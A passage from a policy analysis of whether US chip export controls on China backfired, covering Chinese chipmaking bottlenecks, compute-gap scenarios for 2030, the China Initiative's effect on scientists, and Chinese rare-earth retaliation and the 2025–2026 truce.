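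Printing is the first of two major bottlenecks in China's chip production. The finest chip patterns normally require extreme ultraviolet machines, which only ASML makes and is barred from selling to China. SMIC instead prints its finest layers in several passes on older machines, and every pass adds cost and another chance of error. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of the Ascend chips produced worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. At 40%, a factory has to process twice as much silicon as it would at 80% to get the same number of good chips. The doubling in a year is also some of the best evidence for critics of the export controls, because it is what we would expect if SMIC were learning through practice.

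The other bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI chip's processor and feed it data quickly. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, lists this memory among the things China still cannot reliably produce, along with chip-printing machines and advanced design software. Chinese companies are working on it, and *CXMT listing signals acceleration of China's memory self-sufficiency strategy* (Hsiao, 2026) describes how a stock market listing will help the memory maker CXMT finance more production.

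*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the US and its partners as still dominant in semiconductors and cloud computing after four years of broad controls, but level with China in AI models. China has evidently done better at building strong models with scarce chips than at making chips.

### Doing more with fewer chips

DeepSeek's work is the best-known example. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* credits the company's V3 model, released in December 2024, with several new methods that greatly reduced the cost of training and running it. The model has 671 billion adjustable numbers but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. It handles many of them in 8 bits instead of 16, which halves the memory they need. DeepSeek trained it on H800 chips, a version of the H100 whose links to other chips Nvidia had slowed to comply with the first controls.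 DeepSeek's engineers set aside part of each chip to manage traffic over those links.

Only the last of these methods addresses a problem that the controls created. The others save money for any developer, and American companies could use them because DeepSeek published them. A method that doubles the useful work of each chip does so for a company with 100,000 chips as well as for one with 10,000. More efficient methods let China reach a given level of AI with less compute, but they narrow the gap with the US only while Americans lack them.

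Chinese developers have not treated efficiency as a substitute for chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. The finished models do not reveal the experiments that such a shortage prevented.

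### What American companies have lost

The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed 31 of its more than 270 members in July 2026. *美最新报告：对华出口管制没有获得战略收益，反而重创美企利益* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 71% had faced delays in getting export licences, 73% had lost orders to Chinese competitors because of delays, and over 80% said Chinese or other foreign suppliers offered similar products. The last two percentages fit a base of the 22 companies that had faced delays, so probably only about 16 lost orders to Chinese competitors. The companies work in energy and health care as well as technology, and they have an interest in faster licences. Still, the survey is direct evidence that some Chinese buyers switch suppliers when American goods arrive late.

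CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*, like the Cairo Review article, warns that lost Chinese sales will leave American chip companies with less to spend on research. For most AI chips this has not yet happened. Nvidia took a charge of about $5.5 billion when the government restricted the H20 in 2025, but its revenue in the previous financial year was $130.5 billion, about 13% of it from China. Other customers wanted more chips than Nvidia could make. Lost Chinese sales would be more likely to reduce research spending if that demand fell, or at toolmakers, which rely more on Chinese orders.

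In September 2026 a more dramatic claim circulated, that the controls had helped China remove its chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* bases this claim on a South China Morning Post report about data from the bank Morgan Stanley. The bank looked at 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock exchange board for technology firms, between 2022 and 2026. Companies working on technologies for which China depends on foreigners made up about one in five listings in 2026, up from fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to the semiconductor supply chain.

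Morgan Stanley counted companies that had raised money to try to remove chokepoints, whether or not they had succeeded. A company can go public years before it has a competitive product, and may never have one. The rising share may also reflect the preferences of Chinese regulators, who influence which firms can list. The data support one step in the mechanism, the flow of money to domestic suppliers, but they don't support TechRadar's further suggestion that China may no longer need American hardware even if the restrictions ended overnight.

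### What Chinese firms did after an earlier control

Unlike the evidence above, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that faced a control with similar ones that did not. It studies a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 categories, but after a review officials dropped 18 and controlled the remaining 59.

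The economists compared Chinese firms that had imported the 59 controlled kinds of goods with firms that had imported only the 18 kinds left uncontrolled. They measured how much each group changed after 2007 and treated the difference as the effect of the rule. For example, if patents rose by ten in the first group and by six in the second, the rule would account for four. This method removes the effects of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as the general growth of Chinese research. The economists also studied Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods.

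| Outcome after the 2007 rule | Change relative to comparison firms |
|---|---|
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from the US | −89.5% |
| Importers' purchases of controlled goods from all countries | −55.4% |
| Importers' research spending | +49.1% |
| Importers' patent applications | +41.3% |
| Importers' applications in the controlled technologies | +65.1% |
| Importers' sales | −3.4% |
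| Importers' capital | −5.7% |
| Chinese suppliers' applications in the controlled technologies | +361% |

The rule cut imports, and other countries did not fill the whole gap. But the affected firms did more research, and Chinese suppliers concentrated theirs on the technologies that the US had restricted. The effect on importers began quickly and lasted at least six years. The economists still found an increase when they counted only patent applications that were later granted, to exclude copies of foreign technology.

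The 361% increase is from a low base: the average rose from about two applications a year per hundred suppliers to about nine. The data on who supplied whom also date from 2014, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers because of the rule, and counting them would exaggerate how strongly existing suppliers responded.

Another weakness of the comparison is that China's own policy could have raised patenting in the same technologies at the same time. Many of the controlled goods were electrical machinery, which includes semiconductors, and CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* describes a 2006 Chinese plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors and launched "mega projects" to achieve it. Liu and colleagues partly addressed this by matching each affected firm with a very similar one and accounting for industry. Patents still rose in the matched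 comparison, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

The study makes it likely that export controls can increase innovation in the country they target, but the increase may not be enough to make that country stronger. The affected firms' sales and capital fell, and the economists do not know whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in productivity. A firm that lost an American component in 2007 could also buy the machines to make a replacement, whereas SMIC cannot buy the machines it would need to match TSMC.

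### Whether China would have done it anyway

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It made an early attempt with the 2006 plan, set up the first national chip fund in 2014, and in 2015 wrote chip self-sufficiency into "Made in China 2025", its programme for advanced manufacturing. Naura, a leading Chinese toolmaker, received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021 alone. FDD concludes that American controls did not start the drive for self-reliance and have made it much harder to complete. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* says the controls "clearly accelerated" the drive. Both can be right, since the controls could have sped up a drive they did not start.

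Whether the controls backfired depends on how large China's chip industry would have become without them. Continued sales by Nvidia might have kept it small, or state funding might have made it grow just as fast, and its actual growth is consistent with both possibilities. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) dismisses the controls partly because China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. That period begins five years before the broad controls, and the share might have risen more without them.

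China's record before the controls gives some idea of what it could do alone. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, found mixed results in chips. According to its *Made in China 2025* (2025), China missed its goals in markets where a few strong foreign companies dominated and newcomers needed huge investments and closely held know-how. Export controls stop foreign companies from competing for Chinese customers, which supports the critics. But they don't make the investment or know-how easier to get, and controls on tools make both harder to get.

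CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* reports that the first controls caused price spikes and job losses in China's chip industry, but also prompted an all-out government effort to build an entirely Chinese supply chain. It is uncertain how well the government is spending its money on this effort. Huawei has a leading role, and other Chinese chip firms are wary of its influence, according to the policy journal *American Affairs*.

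The evidence best supports the view that the controls sped up a Chinese push for self-reliance that was already under way and well funded. The controls on ZTE and Huawei in 2018 and 2019 probably did the most to change minds in China, because they showed that Washington was willing to cut off major Chinese companies. Each later control has revealed less about US intentions. Bresnick argues that strict controls would now add little to Beijing's push, because Chinese leaders know that the US could restrict chips again at any time. If so, the early controls are more likely to have backfired than the current ones, and repealing the current ones would not undo the harm.

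### Whether selling chips would slow China down

Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) proposes selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones, so that Chinese companies have less reason to invest in their own. Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and AI increasingly runs partly on such devices and partly in data centres. If Huawei's data centre chips became nearly as good as Nvidia's, the paper warns, customers in those regions might buy everything from Huawei.

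ITIF likewise opposes broad chip bans but wants to keep the controls on chipmaking machines because "It's much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish." The distinction makes sense because Chinese companies that cannot buy a foreign chip can buy a domestic one, and their money then helps the domestic maker improve. There is no domestic version of an extreme ultraviolet machine for Chinese factories to buy. ITIF is less convincing when it describes the H20 as comparable to the H100. The two chips have similar memory, but the H20 calculates at less than a sixth of the speed, so restricting it withheld less than ITIF implies.

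Bresnick thinks advocates of chip sales misunderstand Chinese strategy. Beijing is buying American chips for its present needs while funding a domestic industry to replace them, and selling it more chips helps meet those needs without stopping the effort to replace them. He points out that the Chinese army also benefits. Its purchasing documents include requests for American-designed chips and mention DeepSeek, whose models were trained on American hardware. He concedes that much military AI, such as software that recognises targets in images, does not need advanced chips.

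Which side is right depends on what is holding Huawei back. Bresnick observes that China cannot make enough good AI chips to meet its own demand, and the purchasing orders guarantee Chinese producers a share of the market. Huawei's output then depends on how many working chips SMIC can make and how much memory Huawei can get. Nvidia's return would hurt Huawei if it lacked customers, but under these conditions Nvidia's sales would add to China's compute without reducing Huawei's output much. Beijing's efforts to discourage H200 purchases would also be odd if it thought American chips were essential or harmless to its plans.

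Brookings and ITIF could reply that shortages also affect later years. Scarcity lets Huawei charge more and attracts investors to new factories. It also makes programmers who would rather keep using CUDA, the software that ties them to Nvidia's chips, rewrite their code for Huawei's, and they may not switch back. IFP, a think tank that studies innovation policy, acknowledges that limited sales of a stronger Nvidia chip could in theory hold Huawei back, but warns that they would also erode America's main advantage, its compute. Judging which effect is larger requires estimates of how soon each would occur.

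### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

The research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, which describes two scenarios for US policy, on December 2, 2026. In the looser scenario, President Trump bargains with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American compute through the large American cloud providers. In the stricter one, the US enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium Group estimates the compute gap in each scenario for both weak and strong growth in Chinese chipmaking. The compute gap here is the compute installed in the US divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms.

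| Compute gap in 2030 | Weak growth in Chinese chipmaking | Strong growth in Chinese chipmaking |
|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 17x | 5x |

Rhodium Group defines the gap when it presents the looser scenario and appears to use the same measure for the strict one. The two don't line up perfectly in 2027. The gap reaches 7x that year under the looser policy, while strict enforcement doubles it from 6x to 12x. Small differences between the scenarios therefore mean little, but most of the differences in the table are large. (The Hudson Institute's warning of a 17-fold gap by 2027 compares single chips and has nothing to do with the 17x here.)

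If the US has 100 units of compute in 2030 in every case, China has 20 under the looser policy with weak growth in chipmaking and 33 with strong growth. Under strict enforcement, it has 6 or 20. Strong chipmaking growth therefore adds about 14 units under either policy, and the looser policy adds about 14 whether that growth is weak or strong. By these estimates, access to American compute would add as much to China's total in 2030 as a successful chip industry of its own.

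Suppose, as the critics' argument requires at its strongest, that strict enforcement is the only cause of strong Chinese growth, and that growth would have been weak under the looser policy. The US lead in 2030 is then 5x under either policy, but strict enforcement gives the US a larger lead until then. If strict enforcement explains only part of the growth, it also leaves the US with a larger lead in 2030. The argument that strict controls backfire must therefore rest on what happens after 2030, on lost leverage, or on retaliation, such as China's limits on rare earths.

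The critics' case could become stronger after 2030. Suppose that American compute and the American compute available to China both grow by 40% a year from then, while China's home-made compute grows by 60% a year. With strict enforcement, all 20 of China's units in 2030 are home-made, and the gap shrinks from 5x to 2.6x by 2035. With the looser policy, about 6 units are home-made and 14 are American, and the gap shrinks only to 3.9x. These growth rates are invented to illustrate how two policies with the same result in 2030 could have different results later.

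In a crisis over Taiwan, the US could switch off the compute that Chinese companies rent from American providers, but not chips made in China. Renting out compute preserves this leverage better than selling chips, because the US cannot recall chips already in Chinese data centres. The leverage lasts only as long as Beijing tolerates dependence on American compute, and Rhodium Group expects China to keep pursuing self-reliance.

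How much the later years matter depends partly on how fast AI will advance, which is disputed. Rhodium Group describes one camp, including Anthropic, that thinks AI may soon be able to build its own successors and that the US has limited time to use its compute lead. To this camp, a gap of 12x in 2027 is worth more than any leverage in 2035. The other camp, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects gradual progress, which makes a lasting hold on the Chinese market more valuable. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead without sustained investment at home.

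Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies, because fear of retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House will keep the US from committing to either. That could be worse than either policy, because the threat of strict controls would push Beijing to keep building its own chips while gaps in enforcement let it keep getting American compute.

### Driving scientists to China

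The US has also tried to deny China knowledge by restricting people. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) includes personnel, along with chips and capital, among the subjects of export controls. A chip ban weakens China at first, but a policy that drives a scientist from the US to China immediately strengthens China and weakens the US. The main security gain is that the scientist can't pass on secrets they might have learned by staying.

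Qian Xuesen is the classic case. He came from China to study in the US in 1935, helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, and advised the US military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship. The next year the government accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party, which he denied, and withdrew his security clearance. When he prepared to leave for China, officials detained him and kept him under close restrictions for five years, partly so his knowledge would go out of date. They deported him in 1955, during talks in which China released captured American airmen.

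Qian went on to lead China's missile programme. In 1966 China launched a missile with a live nuclear warhead, and in 1970 it put its first satellite into orbit. Dan Kimball, a former secretary of the navy who had known Qian, called his deportation "the stupidest thing this country ever did". China would probably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied it with rockets and blueprints in the late 1950s. But he very likely sped up and improved the programme, and his citizenship application suggests he would have stayed in the US if the government had let him keep working. Deporting him therefore backfired, unless he was a spy, and nobody has produced convincing evidence that he was.

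In November 2018 the Justice Department began the China Initiative, a programme to prosecute economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. In many cases, prosecutors instead accused academics of failing to disclose Chinese funding or positions. MIT Technology Review found 77 cases with 148 defendants by December 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter. Prosecutors dropped charges against Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. The department ended the initiative a month later and acknowledged that it had created a perception of bias.

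*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023), a study in PNAS, looked for its effect on scientists of Chinese descent. The study tracked researchers' careers through the institutions named on more than 200 million papers, counting a departure when someone who had been publishing from an American institution began publishing from a foreign one instead. Departures rose from 900 in 2010 to 2,621 in 2021, and the share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48% to 67%.

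In a survey of 1,304 professors of Chinese descent at American universities, conducted between December 2021 and March 2022, about 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had won federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them. But 89% of the professors surveyed said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science and technology.

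The survey is good evidence of fear, although frightened professors may have been more likely to answer. The count of departures is weaker evidence that the initiative caused scientists to leave. Departures were already rising before 2018, when Chinese universities were offering better pay and laboratories, and the pandemic and hostility towards Asian Americans gave people further reasons to go. The count also doesn't measure how many of those who left worked on anything of military value. Losing a few hundred specialists in AI or chip design could harm US security more than losing thousands of other scientists.

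The cases of real espionage count in the initiative's favor. The Justice Department listed among its successes the conviction of Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer who had tried to steal jet engine technology from GE Aviation. But Belgian police had arrested Xu in April 2018, seven months before the initiative began, so prosecutors had not needed it to catch him.

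## How China can retaliate through supplies the US needs

China dominates supplies that the US needs, just as the US and its allies dominate the supply of AI chips. Chinese companies refine metals and make magnets, motors and batteries for American missiles, radars, drones and data centres, and since 2023 the Chinese government has restricted what they can export. If the US uses export controls to limit China's compute, China could retaliate by tightening its own controls, leaving the US with fewer weapons.

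### How a trade network becomes a weapon

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how ordinary trade gives governments this power. Companies prefer to deal with whoever already has the most customers, as when a bank joins the payment network that other banks use. Over time a few hubs handle most of the traffic, and newcomers struggle to compete even if they offer something better. Nobody builds these hubs for coercion, but a government with legal power over one can cut off its enemies, which the paper calls the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through, called the panopticon effect after a prison design that lets one guard see every cell.

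A government can do little with a hub unless it has the laws and agencies to control it. With its allies, the US could monitor international bank messages and shut countries out of the messaging system. It could also spy on internet traffic passing through American companies, but it had no legal way to make those companies cut other countries off. Similarly, China dominated the rare earth trade long before it had a modern export control law.

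Farrell and Newman expected that a state harmed by a chokepoint, or afraid of one, might leave the network, build an alternative or turn the network against the stronger state. After the West sanctioned Russia in 2014, Vladimir Putin said the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on".

Fishman, a former US sanctions official writing in *Foreign Affairs*, thinks a country needs a near monopoly to create a chokepoint. Even a large oil supplier can't create one, because oil comes from too many sellers for one of them to decide who gets it. His examples of near monopolies are the dollar, which features in nearly 90% of currency trades, Nvidia, with more than 85% of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths.

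China's leverage depends as much on how long it can keep the US short of a material as on its share of the market. If American factories hold six months' stock of a metal and a new supplier needs three years to start, China can cause a shortage lasting two and a half years. If they held three years' stock, the same monopoly would give China very little leverage.

### What the US needs from China

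Rare earths are 17 metals with such similar chemistry that refiners struggle to separate them. Their most important use is in very strong magnets, which turn motors and move missile fins and the heads in data centres' hard disks. Small amounts of two of these metals, dysprosium and terbium, keep the magnets working at high temperatures. Chip factories also use rare earths, for example in some of the thin films they deposit on silicon wafers.

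| Supply | Some American uses | China's share of world production | Time to replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined rare earths | Magnets, lasers, chipmaking | About 90% | Two to five years for a refinery, often over ten for a mine |
| Rare-earth magnets | Missiles, jets, drones, hard disks | Over 90% | About three years for a large factory |
| Gallium | Military radar, power electronics | About 99% of newly produced metal | One to three years at an existing alumina refinery |
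| Germanium | Night vision, optical fibre | About 60% | One to four years at an existing zinc smelter |
| Drone batteries | Small military and civilian drones | About 80% of lithium-ion cells | Months for small numbers, years for mass production |

The shares are approximate and mostly reflect estimates for 2024 by the US Geological Survey and the International Energy Agency. The times are even rougher because they are based on the schedules of announced projects, which often run late.

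The US could probably supply its armed forces with rare earths long before it could supply its carmakers, because weapons need only small quantities. An F-35 fighter contains about 418 kilograms of rare earths, according to the Pentagon, so building 150 a year would take about 63 tonnes. In July 2025 MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, won Pentagon backing for a new factory that would raise its output to 10,000 tonnes of magnets a year. The company expected to open the factory in 2028.

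Particular metals are a harder problem for the US. In 2025 China refined essentially all the world's samarium, which goes into magnets that can withstand the heat inside a missile. In August of that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that one maker of drone parts for the US military had delayed orders by up to two months while it looked for magnets from outside China.

Gallium is a by-product of making aluminium, and germanium is mostly a by-product of making zinc. Higher prices do little to increase the supply of either until plants that earn their money from the main metal add equipment to recover the by-product. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete Chinese ban on exports of both would cut US economic output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The economic loss is a poor measure of the effect on security, because the US Navy has no quick substitute for the gallium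 in its newest radars.

In October 2024, China sanctioned Skydio, the largest American drone maker, over sales to Taiwan, a dispute unrelated to chips. The battery supplier Skydio depended on stopped deliveries, and Skydio rationed customers to one battery per drone for several months.

### Which American measures China was answering

China's restrictions have usually followed an American or allied measure by days, but the measure was not always a chip control.

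| American or allied measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| Chip controls of October 2022, and Dutch limits on chipmaking tools of June 30, 2023 | July 3, 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| Controls on more tools and companies, December 2, 2024 | December 3, 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US |
| Worldwide tariffs, April 2, 2025 | April 4, 2025: licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
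| Affiliates rule, September 29, 2025 | October 9, 2025: much broader rare-earth controls |
| Restrictions on robots and on Chinese companies, July 2026 | August 5, 2026: tighter control of drone parts |

China's export licensing rules of April 2025 did the most damage. They cover samarium, dysprosium, terbium and four other metals, and Ford had to close a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it ran out of rare-earth magnets. The rules came two days after President Trump announced tariffs, which suggests they were retaliation for those, although *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) presents them as retaliation for the chip controls. Licensing also lets Beijing monitor buyers, because applicants have to describe their customers and what those customers will do with the goods.

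China's December 2024 ban on exporting antimony and other minerals to the US was a direct response to US export controls, but middlemen got around it. Reuters found that in the following months the US imported unusually large amounts of antimony from Thailand and Mexico, much of it probably Chinese. The US has the same problem with middlemen who smuggle Nvidia chips into China.

### The affiliates rule and the controls of October 2025

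The Bureau of Industry and Security keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters may not supply without a licence, and it usually refuses to grant one. A listed company could often keep buying through a subsidiary with another name. On September 29, 2025, the bureau closed this gap with the affiliates rule, which extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by companies on the list. The bureau said in the Federal Register (2025) that it had modelled the threshold on the Treasury's practice. The rule, which the law firm Baker McKenzie calls a major shift in policy, took effect immediately and applied far beyond AI.

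US allies were also affected. Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, belonged to a listed Chinese company. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia on September 30. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The American rule was only part of the cause, because the Dutch had their own complaints about the owner.

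On October 9 China's commerce ministry issued new controls on five more rare earths, refining technology and some battery materials. China also put 14 foreign organisations on its "unreliable entity" list, according to Jones Day's *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025). The boldest new rule applied to goods made outside China. According to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), foreign exporters would need Chinese approval for certain products if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. A European company selling a $1 million machine to an American customer would have had to ask Beijing's permission if the Chinese rare-earth materials in it were worth $1,000.

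China copied much of its rare earth export controls from US rules. The legal site Mondaq identifies Chinese versions of two American rules, one for foreign goods with controlled content and one for foreign goods made with controlled technology. White & Case's *China imposes extraterritorial jurisdiction and a 50% Rule for export controls* describes a 50% ownership rule like the one Washington had issued ten days before. The commerce ministry also chose similar targets. Project Blue's *China's Ministry of Commerce announces enhanced export controls on rare earths* reports special scrutiny of exports for making advanced logic and memory chips and for AI with possible military uses. These controls bear out Farrell and Newman's prediction that targeted states would turn the network against the stronger state.

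It is less clear that the affiliates rule caused the October controls. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Expands Export Control*, the ministry said it acted because foreigners had been passing Chinese rare earths and technology to military users. The controls also came only ten days after the affiliates rule, which is a short time to write so many technical rules. The ministry had probably prepared most of them already, and the affiliates rule gave it an occasion to publish them three weeks before President Trump was due to meet President Xi Jinping.

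On October 10 Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff on Chinese goods from November 1, along with export controls on critical software. China's battery controls were due to start on November 8, and part of its rules on foreign-made goods on December 1 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Neither government carried out its threats. Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in South Korea on October 30, and by November 10 both governments had suspended their newest measures for a year.

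### What each side gave up

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended | Affiliates rule; port fees on Chinese ships | October 2025 controls; general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony |
| Also conceded | Cut one tariff from 20% to 10% | Soybean purchases; action on the ingredients of fentanyl |
| Kept | Chip and toolmaking controls of 2022 to 2024; the Entity List | Licences for seven rare earths; ban on sales of dual-use goods to US military users |

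The US ended up with slightly better terms on paper than it had on September 28, the day before the affiliates rule. It again had no affiliates rule, and China had lifted its general ban on three metals. But China kept the restrictions that matter most to weapons makers. The White House said China would issue general licences that would in effect remove its controls since 2023. A year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their level before the trade war escalated in 2025, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters report.

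The US also lost some freedom to use its own controls, starting before the affiliates rule. In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that letting Nvidia sell the H20 to China again was part of a deal over magnets. In December, the Financial Times reported that, to protect the truce, the administration had dropped plans to sanction China's main spy agency over a hacking campaign and would avoid major new export controls. Bresnick says the rare-earth controls "spooked" Washington into relaxing its technology policy.

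This loss of freedom was temporary. The truce had made American officials slower to act, but it did not give Beijing a veto over chip controls, which the US tightened again in November 2026 with the rule on overseas data centres. Ganglani reports that the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and China threatened to respond.

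### The countermeasures of August 2026

The truce did not stop smaller exchanges. On July 28, 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, barred imports of new models of foreign advanced robots and power inverters that it considers a security risk. Three days later, the Department of Homeland Security blacklisted 43 more Chinese companies. *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026), from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, also mentions a Pentagon list of 130 research institutions in China, Russia and Iran, and reports that the administration might ban advanced Chinese AI models.

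China responded on August 5. Its most important step concerned drones and their key parts and technology. Exports to the US now face strict review case by case, and exporters can no longer use simplified licences. China also:

- banned dealings with six American organisations that it accuses of helping to enforce US sanctions over Xinjiang, and with a testing company that had assisted the communications commission;
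- stopped American certification bodies from carrying out follow-up inspections of factories for China's compulsory product mark;
- opened a national security investigation into imported printers and copiers that run foreign software, its first such investigation in foreign trade.

The ministry called the package "overall restrained" and warned of more countermeasures if the US added restrictions, according to China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026). That description is fair, since the package excluded rare earths and did not ban drone parts outright.

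China's drone controls could still hurt the US, because the Pentagon wants hundreds of thousands of cheap drones and American makers have long bought motors and batteries from China. But American law already stops the Pentagon from buying drones with many Chinese components, so China's controls mostly give military suppliers less time to find other sources. Chip controls have little to do with this episode, since China cited measures on imports, forced labour and telecoms.

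### The truce in December 2026

China's pause on its October 2025 controls was due to end on November 10, 2026, but AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China extended it to January 10, 2027. Washington extended the suspension of its own rule to the same date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The shared deadline shows that if one government revives its rule, it can expect the other to do the same.

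That bargain leaves two Chinese restrictions in place. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need a licence for each sale of the seven rare earths controlled since April 2025. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China has paused its general ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until January 27, but still bans the sale of dual-use goods to American military users.

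Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Beijing seems comfortable with short extensions. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese foreign ministry official, told Reuters that China had learned to fulfil its promises step by step.

### Whether the retaliation amounts to backfire

Even without the chip controls, China would have had its monopolies, and probably the will to use them. In 2010, during a dispute over islands, Chinese rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped for about two months. Some researchers doubt that Beijing ordered the stoppage, but Japan believed it had. In February 2026 China restricted exports to some Japanese organisations, citing Japan's "remilitarization". The Skydio case was about Taiwan, and the licence requirements of April 2025 followed US tariffs.

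China also had much of the legal basis for retaliation in place before the US chip controls of October 2022. It announced its unreliable entity list in 2019, and its export control law took effect in December 2020. These dates are only limited evidence that China acted independently of US controls, because it announced the list two weeks after the US restricted Huawei, and Chinese officials were openly studying American methods. The early US controls probably led China to develop these tools sooner, even if the later ones did not.

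There is a stronger case that the tariffs backfired than that the chip controls did. The tariffs prompted the magnet shortage, and to end it the US gave up one of its chip controls, the restriction on the H20. If that restriction made the US safer, the tariffs hurt US security by leading the US to drop it.

The affiliates rule failed, as it was in force for six weeks and has been of no use to the US since. It may also have backfired, because China now has a tested plan for controlling foreign-made goods and can revive it at short notice. However, it seems quite likely that China would have published the plan anyway in the weeks before the South Korean summit, in which case the rule did less harm.

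The chip controls of 2022 to 2024 have hurt US security mainly by leading China to cut off gallium, germanium and antimony used in American weapons. Delays to radars and missiles could outweigh the benefit of a modest reduction in China's compute, but the public evidence so far shows higher prices, shipments rerouted through other countries and some late orders. These effects probably harm US security less than a large cut in China's compute would help it.

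Retaliation also harms China. The Economist's *Xi Jinping's weaponisation of rare-earth elements from China will ultimately backfire* argues that China loses leverage each time it restricts rare-earth supplies, because customers look for alternatives. BMW and Renault already sell electric cars whose motors contain no rare earths. After 2010 Japan helped finance an Australian producer, Lynas, and cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from about 90% to about 60%.

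China's monopoly would hurt the US most in a war over Taiwan, when missile factories would need to work at full speed. By using the monopoly in peacetime, Beijing has given the US a warning and some time to prepare. If new mines and magnet factories open before any war starts, the retaliation will have left the US more secure than if China had held back.

The US remained dependent on Chinese rare earths despite an earlier warning. When prices soared after 2010, the American company Molycorp reopened the country's main rare-earth mine. Prices then collapsed as China exported more, and Molycorp went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of world mining has fallen from about 97% to about 70% since 2010, but China still does about 90% of the refining. The Pentagon's 2025 deal with MP Materials includes a guaranteed minimum price to keep cheap Chinese supplies from ruining the company in the same way.

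### Whether giving way invites the next threat

Opponents of the truce argue that the US concession itself does harm. Bresnick argues that Washington may be giving up a long-term technological advantage for short-term stability. If China can win relief from American controls by threatening to withhold magnets, it has a strong reason to make the threat again.

If giving way encourages China to make more threats, the harm could outweigh the immediate benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the affiliates rule adds two units of security a year, and that China's October controls would take away five units a year for the three years the US needs to build new factories. Giving up the rule for those three years loses six units but avoids losing 15. But if China then makes three more threats and the US gives up another six units each time, it loses 24 units in total. If standing firm once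 would have prevented the later threats, the US should have accepted the shortage and lost 15 units instead.

Defenders of the truce can answer that standing firm might not have prevented Chinese export restrictions, since China also imposes them for reasons unrelated to American controls. They can add that the US gave way when it was weakest. In June 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio said China had "cornered the market" in rare earths. Farrell quotes the remark in *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, published in his newsletter, Programmable Mutter. A government that discovers such a dependence gains from delay if it uses the time to build stocks and factories. By December 2026 the truce had given the US 13 months, but MP Materials' big magnet factory was not due until 2028.

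China's behaviour since the truce is mixed evidence on whether it will keep using rare earths as leverage. It has slowed shipments and renewed its concessions two months at a time, as a government might if it found the threat of cutting supplies useful. Yet in August 2026 it responded to American restrictions without using rare earths, perhaps because it wanted to keep the truce or knew its customers were already looking for other suppliers.

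## How a US lead can give China a reason to strike first

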